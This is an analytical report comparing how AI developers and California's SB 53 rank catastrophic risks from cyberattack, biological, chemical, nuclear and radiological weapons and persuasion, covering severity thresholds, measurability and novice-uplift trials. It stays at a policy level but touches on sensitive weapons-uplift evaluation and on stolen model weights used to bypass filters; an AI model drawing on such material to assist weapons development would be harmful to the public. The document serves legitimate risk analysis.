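A single cyberattack would probably rank below a pandemic because its losses would be smaller, even if a dollar of damage counted the same in both. COVID-19 did an estimated $16 trillion of harm to the United States, and it would take 1,600 cyberattacks costing $10 billion each to match that.

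But expected damages include the many moderate harms. Suppose that cyberattacks cost the world $200 billion a year and that AI raises the total by 10%, or $20 billion a year. Suppose also that a deliberate pandemic would cost $16 trillion. The table shows how much AI would add to expected damages under two assumptions about the likelihood of such a pandemic. All the inputs except the cost of the pandemic are invented.

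| Case | Without AI | With AI | Added expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | $200 billion a year | $220 billion a year | $20 billion |
| Pandemic, less likely | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1.5 in 10,000 a year | $800 million |
| Pandemic, more likely | 1 in 1,000 a year | 3 in 1,000 a year | $32 billion |

Cyber ranks first if the pandemic is less likely and second if it is more likely. A rule that counts only attacks that are catastrophic on their own would exclude the $20 billion, because the total could consist entirely of smaller attacks. That rule fits poorly with high expected damages, Anthropic's first criterion for choosing threats. Taken literally, that criterion could put cyber first even without a mass-casualty attack.

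The rule has a reasonable defence. Companies can insure themselves against ordinary losses and rebuild their systems, and a society can absorb many such losses in a year, but it may not recover from one disaster that kills millions of people or brings down its institutions. This is a good reason to give the largest harms extra weight, but it does not justify giving the smaller ones no weight, particularly when they are already happening and the probability of a pandemic is so uncertain.

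#### Cyber as a route to other catastrophes

The words "on its own" also exclude the harm that hacking makes possible. Anthropic's industry recommendations for biological and chemical weapons ask developers to show that neither using the product nor stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will make attackers much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

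A model that is very good at hacking could help people steal another model's weights, which would weaken the protections against biological misuse. A company could have a model stolen this way even if its own models were poor at hacking, since the thieves might use a rival's. How much this matters depends on how hard the weights are to steal and how much a stolen model would help with a biological weapon, both of which are uncertain. Still, developers have reason to test cyber capabilities thoroughly even if they think that only a biological attack could kill millions.

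## The case for testing other weapons in their own right

Developers study chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons less closely than biological weapons or cyberattacks. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for TIME, that this is dangerous. Rebecca Hersman used to run the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They are glad that companies test for pandemic risks, but they think the field has come to treat one "lone wolf virus terrorist" as the most serious threat and pays far less attention to other actors and threats.

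Hersman and Nelson begin with a 2023 White House briefing to which Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. By his account, a chatbot had given him the recipe. Hersman and Nelson accept that AI has lowered the barriers to such an attack. But they point out that AI companies have publicly committed to reducing risks from chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and from explosives as well.

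They object partly to the kind of attacker the tests assume. A lone amateur does not need the same help as an organised group or a government, so a test built around the amateur may miss help that matters to the others. This objection is a little unfair to the developers, because Anthropic has a separate threshold for well-resourced teams and OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology and chemistry covers help given to experts. But neither threshold applies to a model that helps a government build nuclear weapons. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), a research agenda for the US military, considers all four kinds of weapon, and states as well as terrorists.

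### Biological tests as a stand-in for chemical ones

Hersman and Nelson also argue that pandemic viruses are a poor proxy for other threats. Making a chemical weapon, an improvised explosive or a biological agent that does not spread between people involves different technical steps from making a contagious virus. They therefore want separate tests for each.

By contrast, OpenAI lets biological results stand for its whole biological and chemical category. The table headed "Biological and Chemical evaluations" in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists ten tests, none of them about chemical weapons. Four test whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work in biology, and the other six require it to make predictions or designs involving proteins, DNA or viruses. OpenAI is retiring two of the ten.

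Anthropic's tests also lean towards biology. Its February *Risk Report* summarises the tests behind its view of two models' chemical and biological weapons capabilities, and every test is biological. The company also pays outside hackers to look for weaknesses in its filters, and the eight harmful questions it gives them are all biological. For its later Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic reached a single judgement covering both chemical and biological risks.

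A proxy of this kind can work because a model that gets better at reading scientific papers and diagnosing failed experiments will probably get better at both chemistry and biology. If the two abilities rise together, a second set of tests would add little. Hersman and Nelson give a good reason to doubt that the abilities always rise together, but they do not cite results showing a model that is weak in biology and dangerous in chemistry.

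A developer that relies on biological tests to decide when to add chemical safeguards will add them too late if a model becomes dangerous in chemistry before biology. If the model becomes dangerous in biology first, the developer will add them early, which is safe but inconvenient for some legitimate chemists.

OpenAI already treats Astra as High for the whole category, so it has to protect against chemical misuse at that level whatever a chemical test finds. The proxy is more worrying at the Critical level. OpenAI concluded that Astra does not need Critical safeguards because it scored below the thresholds on four tests of biological design. In one, the model predicts how mutations change a human protein, and in another, it predicts which mutations will appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve together. Low scores on those tests are some evidence that Astra cannot help experts design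 a new pathogen, but much weaker evidence that it cannot help them design a new chemical weapon, which the Critical level is also meant to cover.

OpenAI could use one of its occasional deep studies to test the chemical abilities of one or two models. This would help show whether biological scores are a reasonable proxy for chemical ability, without testing chemistry in full every time.

### Why developers rank chemical weapons lower

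The developers' main reply is that the worst biological attacks would be more severe. Anthropic adds that a chemical catastrophe would probably require many smaller attacks, giving the authorities chances to detect the campaign before it reached that scale. It says it will still keep examining chemical threats.

This is a good reason to put pandemics first if the aim is to prevent the worst catastrophes. Hersman and Nelson reply that the "lesser" threats could still kill many people and devastate communities, and that they are more probable. They want developers to give more weight to probable attacks and less to apocalyptic ones.

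An attack can be likely without AI making it much more so. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, weapons of mass destruction have always been expensive and complicated to build, while simple, cheap ways to cause local havoc are plentiful. A model adds little to a simple attack that the attacker could carry out without it. OpenAI excludes such cases from its list by requiring that a harm be "net new." This requirement justifies leaving out crude explosives better than it justifies leaving out advanced chemical weapons, which are hard enough to make that expert help could matter.

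People try to use AI for weapons other than viruses. In its September threat report, Anthropic sorted the abuse it had caught into seven areas of harm, two of which were conventional weapons development and biological misuse. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons did not have their own areas.

Hersman and Nelson's last argument for looking at lesser threats is that these may be early signs of greater ones. Someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with a model today, they write, "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow." A safety system that reacts only to signs of a pandemic attack would miss that person. They add that AI can help people evade export controls and conceal their activities, which would be useful to an attacker with any kind of weapon.

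The idea is plausible, but the essay gives no case of an attacker who moved from one weapon to the other. It is also mainly an argument for monitoring, because developers notice dangerous users by watching how people use a released model. Testing before release cannot identify anyone, but it helps indirectly by showing which kinds of chemical assistance to watch for. Anthropic's reply makes this more important, because it relies on somebody noticing the smaller attacks in time.

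### Why they rank nuclear and radiological weapons lower

Both leading developers used to group nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its policy, tracked all four together. In the 2025 version, the company moved nuclear and radiological threats to its research list. Anthropic once used "CBRN" for its own analysis, but by February 2026 it had narrowed this to "CB".

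Anthropic made the change because it sees materials, more than knowledge, as the main obstacle to nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI similarly says that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but building a working weapon takes extensive expertise, much of it classified, as well as fissile material (the fuel for a nuclear explosion) and specialised equipment.

Biological weapons differ from other weapons in degree. Zarka (2026), in *Revolution or Evolution*, a Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation guide for diplomats, observes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have all traditionally depended on physical materials, specialised facilities and human expertise. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if expertise is the scarcest of the three for biological weapons and materials are the scarcest for nuclear weapons. That is reasonable for a lone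 attacker, who has almost no hope of getting fissile material. A government might have the materials and facilities but too few specialists, in which case a model's knowledge could help it much more. The argument is therefore weakest for the attackers whom Hersman and Nelson say developers neglect.

The argument for a low ranking based on the need for fissile material is also weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so do not need it. Their low ranking has to rest more on severity. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, so it prioritizes them in its research.

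OpenAI has a further reason for leaving both off its main list. The law restricts access to nuclear information and equipment, and OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context". An ordinary biologist can judge a model's answer about a laboratory procedure, but a company may have no employee who is allowed to know whether an answer about a nuclear weapon is right. Writing down the correct answer for a test could also be illegal.

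This explains why OpenAI lacks a good test, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. In the meantime, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building such weapons and tests whether they do. Refusal tests measure how a model behaves and give little information about how much it could help if the refusals failed. In May 2026, more than a year after it moved the category, OpenAI repeated its explanation in nearly the same words and said it would continue to develop threat models.

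Other specialists still treat nuclear weapons as a high priority. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting in California that April where more than 100 experts discussed how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons.

Hersman and Nelson suspect that a lack of classified data is one reason some companies have retreated from earlier safety commitments. Governments know about weapons and attackers, but not enough about what the models can do or how suspicious users behave. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with the necessary security clearances could see both kinds of information.

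### Anthropic's work with the Energy Department

Anthropic has tried something close to this for nuclear weapons. In April 2024, it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Government specialists tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later a successor. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the company believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

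After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

The NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic wrote hundreds of them, some worrying and some harmless, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, so it labelled 96.2% of the whole set correctly.

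Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the invented conversations were worrying. In real use, almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless, so false alarms matter much more than the test could show. Anthropic found some false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of its real traffic. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news, and a second program that reviewed flagged conversations in groups had to clear them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

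The project shows that a company can use classified expertise without holding the secrets itself. It is weaker evidence about where nuclear weapons belong in a ranking, because a classifier finds people who ask about nuclear weapons but does not measure how much a model would help them. The NNSA's tests bear more directly on that question, but Anthropic's announcement does not report their results, so outsiders have to take the nuclear ranking largely on trust. The project does not cover chemical weapons, for which Hersman and Nelson also want separate tests.

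### What past attacks can show

The historical record supports Hersman and Nelson's claim that lesser attacks are more probable. Most published counts draw on the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compiled from public reports. *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks* (DeLuca, Chai and colleagues, 2021) used it to count about 350 chemical attacks between 1970 and 2017. These killed roughly 900 people and injured more than 13,000. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) reports only 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, with nine deaths and 806 injuries.

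A few events dominate both counts. The chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 13 people, and more than 5,000 sought medical care. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, more than half of the biological deaths, and made 17 others ill. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon.

The totals also depend on what researchers count. Another Maryland database, POICN, includes plots and attempts to obtain materials as well as completed attacks. A list of completed attacks leaves out people who tried and failed, or who gave up early because the work was too hard, and an AI model might change their chances of success the most.

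On this record, chemical attacks have been about ten times as common as biological ones and have killed about a hundred times as many people. The record is good evidence about small attacks, because there have been enough of them to count. It says very little about how likely a catastrophe is. If the yearly chance of an event is $p$ and never changes, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is

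$$(1-p)^{50}.$$

If the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic is 1 in 1,000, the chance of going 50 years without one is about 95%, and if the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, it is about 99.95%. Fifty years without one would be likely in either case, so we cannot tell from such a record which figure is closer to the truth. Even with a yearly chance of 6%, there would be nearly a 5% chance of going 50 years without one.

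This leaves analysts plenty of room to disagree. In *Predicting Peril or the Peril of Prediction?* (2011), Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, reviewed their predictions and found little consensus on how serious the threat of CBRN terrorism was or what governments should do about it. He sorted the analysts into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists by how they judged the likelihood and consequences of an attack. All three groups had the same few cases to work with but interpreted them differently, and they disagreed in particular about whether terrorists' past restraint and failures would continue.

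AI makes that question harder, because almost all the recorded attacks took place before anyone had a capable model to consult. The record can serve as a baseline for what people did without AI, but not as a measure of how much a model would add. The formula also assumes that the yearly chance never changes, which is the point in dispute.

The baseline still helps in judging how strongly the greater probability of chemical attacks supports testing for them. The chemical attacks in the database killed about 19 people a year on average. If AI doubled that toll, it would add about 19 expected deaths a year. AI would add as many by raising the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic by less than 3 in a million, assuming the pandemic killed about 7 million people, the lowest estimate for COVID-19. Nobody can rule out a rise that small. AI might also make chemical attacks far deadlier than past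 ones, but the increase would have to be by a very large factor to outweigh even a modest rise in the risk of a pandemic.

Higher probability alone is therefore a weak reason to put chemical weapons ahead of biological ones. Hersman and Nelson's better argument is that developers have published little about chemical weapons. A company that has run ten biological tests and no chemical tests may learn more from its first chemical test than from an eleventh biological one, even if biology is the graver danger.

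## How severe a harm must be, and whether it can be measured

If an AI model gave expert-level help with a chemical attack that killed 100 people, that would be a catastrophe under California law. It would fall well short of what OpenAI defines as severe harm in its *Preparedness Framework*, and even further short of the disasters Anthropic's policy is meant to prevent. A developer that adopts California's threshold has to consider several kinds of weapon, but a developer with a much higher threshold may be able to exclude some of them without asking how likely such attacks are.

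### Where the documents draw the line

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In its 2023 framework, it used the same dollar figure but referred only to harm to "many individuals". OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention proportionate to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms.

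California's figures are much lower. Under SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. An earlier draft set the first figure at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Lawmakers later halved it but kept the $1 billion figure.

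Anthropic gives no figures and uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense. It indicates scale most clearly by comparing harm to COVID-19, but it applies that comparison only to novel weapons. The lowest estimate of COVID-19 deaths, 7 million, is 140,000 times California's threshold of 50.

| Document | Deaths or injuries | Money | Must one incident do the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property | Yes |
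| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No figure; COVID-19 or worse for novel weapons | No figure; COVID-19 or worse for novel weapons | Not stated |

Changing the damage threshold can reverse a ranking. As an invented example, suppose that in any year there is a 20% chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion and a 0.01% chance of one costing over $200 billion, while the chances for a biological attack are 0.2% and 0.1%. A developer that ranks domains by their chance of crossing the threshold would put cyber ahead by a factor of 100 at $1 billion, but biology ahead by a factor of 10 at $200 billion.

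How a threshold weighs lives against money also matters. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for people but 200 times California's for money. The higher threshold therefore counts more against a domain that mainly destroys wealth, such as cyberattack, than against one that mainly kills.

California's threshold is stricter in one respect, because a single incident has to do all the damage. Ten thousand cyberattacks costing $50 million each would do $500 billion of damage, yet none would come near California's $1 billion minimum. OpenAI does not say whether it adds up the damage from separate attacks, but its description of the High threshold for cybersecurity suggests that it does, because the risk described there is a greater volume of existing kinds of attack.

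The documents give few estimates of damage by domain, so most of the evidence about which domains pass comes from the domains they list. Biological weapons pass every severity line. Chemical weapons are also on all three lists, but OpenAI considers them potentially less severe than biological ones, and an attack like the one above would pass only California's line. SB 53 lists radiological weapons with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and doesn't distinguish between the four. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for radiological weapons, partly because of practical obstacles such as access to materials.

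Cyberattacks are harder to classify by severity. SB 53 covers weapons if a model provides expert-level assistance, but it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model as an assistant in an attack that did $2 billion of damage, the attack would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, although the damage is twice the minimum. OpenAI tracks both kinds of cyberattack under its higher severity threshold, while Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The usual view that cyberattacks meet a low threshold but not a high one therefore fits Anthropic's policy better than OpenAI's.

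OpenAI uses two severity thresholds for harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, which is a far lower threshold than the one in its *Preparedness Framework*. The two documents still use nearly the same capability thresholds for biology and cyberattack. In both domains, the upper two tiers in the document for regulators repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so the change in the definition of harm made almost no difference to the abilities OpenAI looks for. The document for regulators lists more domains mainly because it includes categories named in the law and the EU's code of practice.

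### Four of OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI tracks a domain at every major release only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework in writing these five criteria.

Under OpenAI's 2025 criteria, a risk is plausible if someone can describe a causal path from an AI capability to a severe harm. The path does not need a minimum probability, and nobody needs to have followed it before. OpenAI notes that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Biology's short record of deadly attacks therefore does not count against it under this test, though it could under Anthropic's check against history. In 2023, OpenAI called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". The 2025 criteria exclude dangers that nobody has thought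 of yet, because nobody can describe a path to them, although OpenAI still reviews its categories when it learns something significant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online forum post, welcomes the change, arguing that the "unknown unknowns" category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

A domain counts as severe if at least one plausible threat model reaches the severity threshold. Cyberattack therefore qualifies even if nearly all cyberattacks do far less damage. The test also cannot distinguish a domain where most attacks would be catastrophic from one where only a single unlikely attack would be.

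"Net new" excludes harms that people could already cause with the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines the term generously, so an old outcome counts as new if AI allows a different kind of attacker to cause it, or allows it on a larger scale or at a lower cost. A known biological weapon therefore qualifies if a novice could make it with a model's help, and so does a familiar kind of cyberattack if a model makes it much cheaper. Because the baseline stays at 2021 while models improve, more harms will qualify over time. The test is little help in deciding which domains deserve more study, since a domain where AI has made a severe attack slightly cheaper could pass as well as one where AI has removed the main obstacle.

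SB 53 has a similar but narrower exclusion for risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can use that exclusion for a textbook fact, but probably not for weeks of advice on failed experiments.

The remaining test is that people must feel the harm immediately, or it must be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A pandemic takes months to do its damage, so it qualifies only because it is so hard to stop. A blackout caused by hackers qualifies because people feel it at once, even if engineers can restore the power. The test excludes harms that build up slowly and that people could still correct, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news.

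These tests are pass-or-fail, so together they produce an unranked list of domains. OpenAI put biological tests ahead of chemical ones because of a separate judgement about severity.

### Whether a danger has to be measurable

The fifth test, which is the most contested, requires that OpenAI be able to build or adopt evaluations of abilities that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. A quiz about a dangerous subject would not be enough if people could score well on it without being any closer to causing the harm.

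Measurability matters because OpenAI has to put strong safeguards in place before releasing a model that crosses the High threshold. If no evaluation can detect the crossing, OpenAI has to guess when the commitment applies, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept it. Such a threshold may reassure the public without changing any decision.

Critics object that a danger does not become smaller because it is hard to test. Good tests for a domain produce results that help justify more staff and better tests, so both are harder to justify for a domain without tests. If this continues for several years, a company may know a lot about the dangers it could measure from the start but very little about the others, and may mistake that ignorance for evidence of safety.

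OpenAI's research categories give neglected domains a way onto the main list, because OpenAI promises to invest in rigorous evaluations for them and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. But the framework sets no deadline, and nuclear threats were still in the research stage a year after OpenAI moved them there.

Measurability is also a matter of degree, even for the domains that passed. OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to "meaningful" help for novices. The forum post on the rewritten framework points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a biological or chemical threat, or enabling all of them. The post also describes the High threshold for cyberattack as vague, and warns that models could make human hackers far more effective before they automate anything. If OpenAI accepts this much vagueness in biology and cyber, vagueness alone is a poor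 reason to exclude another domain.

The test makes sense as a condition for setting a precise threshold, but it is much less convincing as a condition for studying a danger closely, because people learn to measure a danger by studying it. OpenAI has also acted before it had a clear measurement, tightening security around Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It could do the same in a domain with weak tests, but it would need some evidence of danger, because otherwise it would have to restrict every model it makes.

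### Persuasion, dropped and restored

Persuasion is a difficult case for these tests. In 2023, OpenAI tracked it alongside cyberattack, CBRN and model autonomy, as part of the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It set risk levels by comparing models with human persuaders. A Medium model was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person. A High model matched someone able to change opinion across a country. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nations.

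In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category. Its recent models had already reached Medium in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The next level was High, and under the old rules OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High after safeguards, so a higher persuasion score could have delayed a release.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for leaving persuasion out of the framework. It believed that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws that would help people trace where online content came from. It also wrote that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which it had tied to a specific definition of severe harm. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed or name measurability as the problem, and it did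 not move persuasion to the research list, where it put nuclear weapons. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI."

OpenAI still had rules about persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, the company said it would restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and keep investigating influence operations. The 2023 persuasion category had also included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. Deception reappeared in a 2025 research category about models that undermine safeguards, and social engineering in one about models that work alone for long periods.

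In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune journalists Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the decision. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said it ignored context, since persuasion might be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the decision a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said more broadly that it would be a troubling trend if companies lowered the priority of risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them.

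An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously defended the decision. He thought it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because it is hard to evaluate before release and is a less clearly defined danger than a weapons attack or a hack. The forum post also supports the removal, although its author remains somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive.

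The most severe harms are the hardest to measure. Researchers can have people talk to a chatbot and see whether their opinions change. Goldman and Kahn mention a study from Cornell and MIT in which such conversations led people to question conspiracy theories, so this kind of test was possible in 2025. But such a test falls far short of showing that a model could swing a national election, and nobody could ethically test whether a model can make people ruin themselves. The abilities that are easy to measure are therefore the least likely to meet OpenAI's standard of closely tracking severe harm.

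The definition of severe harm probably did more to exclude persuasion. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars. If a foreign government used a model to swing an election, the result might do enormous damage to the country and still score close to zero on all three. Under Anthropic's plain-language standard, it might count as the destabilisation of a global system, depending on the country and what followed. Radsch's examples raise a different difficulty, because harm to individual children can be grave without adding up to thousands of injuries. Her objection applies to any framework that deals only with catastrophes, and OpenAI can fairly reply that other rules cover those cases. OpenAI has a weaker reply on elections, because the harm could be very large and its framework has no unit for measuring it.

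Harm from persuasion may also count as irremediable. People can correct a false story, but a model at OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion could presumably convince those same people that it needed no correction.

When European law brought the subject back, OpenAI called it "harmful manipulation", meaning the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. In its document for regulators, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory because this area of risk is new. That is a little odd, since the company was already grading its models on persuasion in 2024. It also gives a reason missing from its 2025 framework, that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is plausible for influence operations, because investigators can look for networks of fake accounts, which do not exist until someone uses the model.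 But a company that relies on monitoring learns about the danger only after people have started to cause harm.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Goldman and Kahn reported that while officials were drafting the code in 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest version had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code specifies harmful manipulation as one of four risks, alongside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control.

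California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess models against them. They must also summarise the assessment results whenever they release a new frontier model. The law does not list manipulation as a catastrophic risk. The closest item is theft by false pretence, which counts only if a model does it without meaningful human oversight and causes one of the law's minimum harms.

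A large developer that follows both sets of rules therefore has to cover CBRN weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control, even if its own criteria would have left some of them out. OpenAI, for example, had already removed manipulation from its own list. But neither set of rules ranks the risks or specifies how a company should divide its specialists' time among them.

OpenAI's document shows uneven compliance. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyberattack, CBRN and loss of control, and sorts models into three tiers for each. It has no tiers for manipulation and is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

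OpenAI is rewriting that framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes OpenAI has described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and it has not said whether the five tests will stay. It could drop or reorder its categories again, but it would still have to cover the risks named in the law.

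SB 53 comes closest to a ranking in a statement of the legislature's intent, where lawmakers wrote that safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A natural reading is that the largest risks should get the most work, but the law leaves each company to judge which those are.

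## What tests show about AI's contribution in each domain

All three positions on priorities depend on how much more people can do with an AI model than without one. In biology, researchers have tested this in a large randomised experiment. In cyber, they mostly measure what models can do alone. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, they have published very little.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

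*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models help beginners do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks modelled on a demanding piece of virology work. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

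The participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, chose their own materials from a stocked laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone took a short course on using language models beforehand, but nobody taught them any biology. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was the share of people who completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a gap that small.

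The lack of a significant difference does not establish that models do not help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. At those rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models greatly hindering novices or more than doubling their success rate.

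The more detailed measures suggest that models helped somewhat. On one core task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered result. Still, a modest benefit fits the data better than no benefit or a large one.

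Unlike a real attacker, participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than joining them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

### Why written plans give a different answer

Anthropic had found a much larger effect when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants in that trial wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Plans from people with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for the control group, which Anthropic calculated as an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant, with or without the model, still made critical failures.

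CSIS reports a similar finding from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for one laboratory procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. The increase sounds larger as a multiple of the odds than as a change in percentages. If 10% of people could write the protocol with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% could write it with a model.

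One reason for the gap between planning and doing is how they are scored. A plan can earn marks for each correct part, but an experiment usually fails if any essential part is wrong. Suppose a job has ten essential steps, and success at each is independent of the others. Someone with a 63% chance at each step would get all ten right about once in 100 attempts, while someone with a 25% chance would do so about once in a million. The first person's plan would earn about 2.5 times the marks, but a group of 77 people like the first, with one attempt each, would have only about an even chance of producing a single success. Real laboratory work is more forgiving because people can repeat a failed step.

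Novices may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues found that models gave workable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes on a task that required exact technical choices. An expert might have caught these mistakes. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but they requested the right ones no more often. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

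Test scores were a poor guide to this result. The models available to participants included OpenAI's o3. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of part of an international report on AI safety, o3 outperforms 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. About 95% of the participants with access to these models still did not complete the core tasks.

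The participants with access may have used the models badly. Forty per cent of them never uploaded an image for a model to examine, even though judging cells by eye was part of the work. But on the one task where enough people succeeded for a comparison, heavy users did no better than light users, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The two trials do not strictly contradict each other. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 lies just inside the range that Hong and colleagues could not rule out, although it is a ratio of marks and theirs is a ratio of people who finished. A reasonable reading is that by mid-2025 models had made it much easier for a novice to find out what to do, but had helped less with doing it. That weakens one part of the case for putting biology first, which is Anthropic's argument that attackers have lacked knowledge and skill and that a model could supply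 both. The trial gives some support to the first half of that argument and very little to the second.

It does not measure how much AI helps experts. CSIS describes a 2026 project in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of them and found that 16 worked. The project needed specially adapted models, a well-equipped laboratory and experienced researchers. A model adds to the abilities such a team already has.

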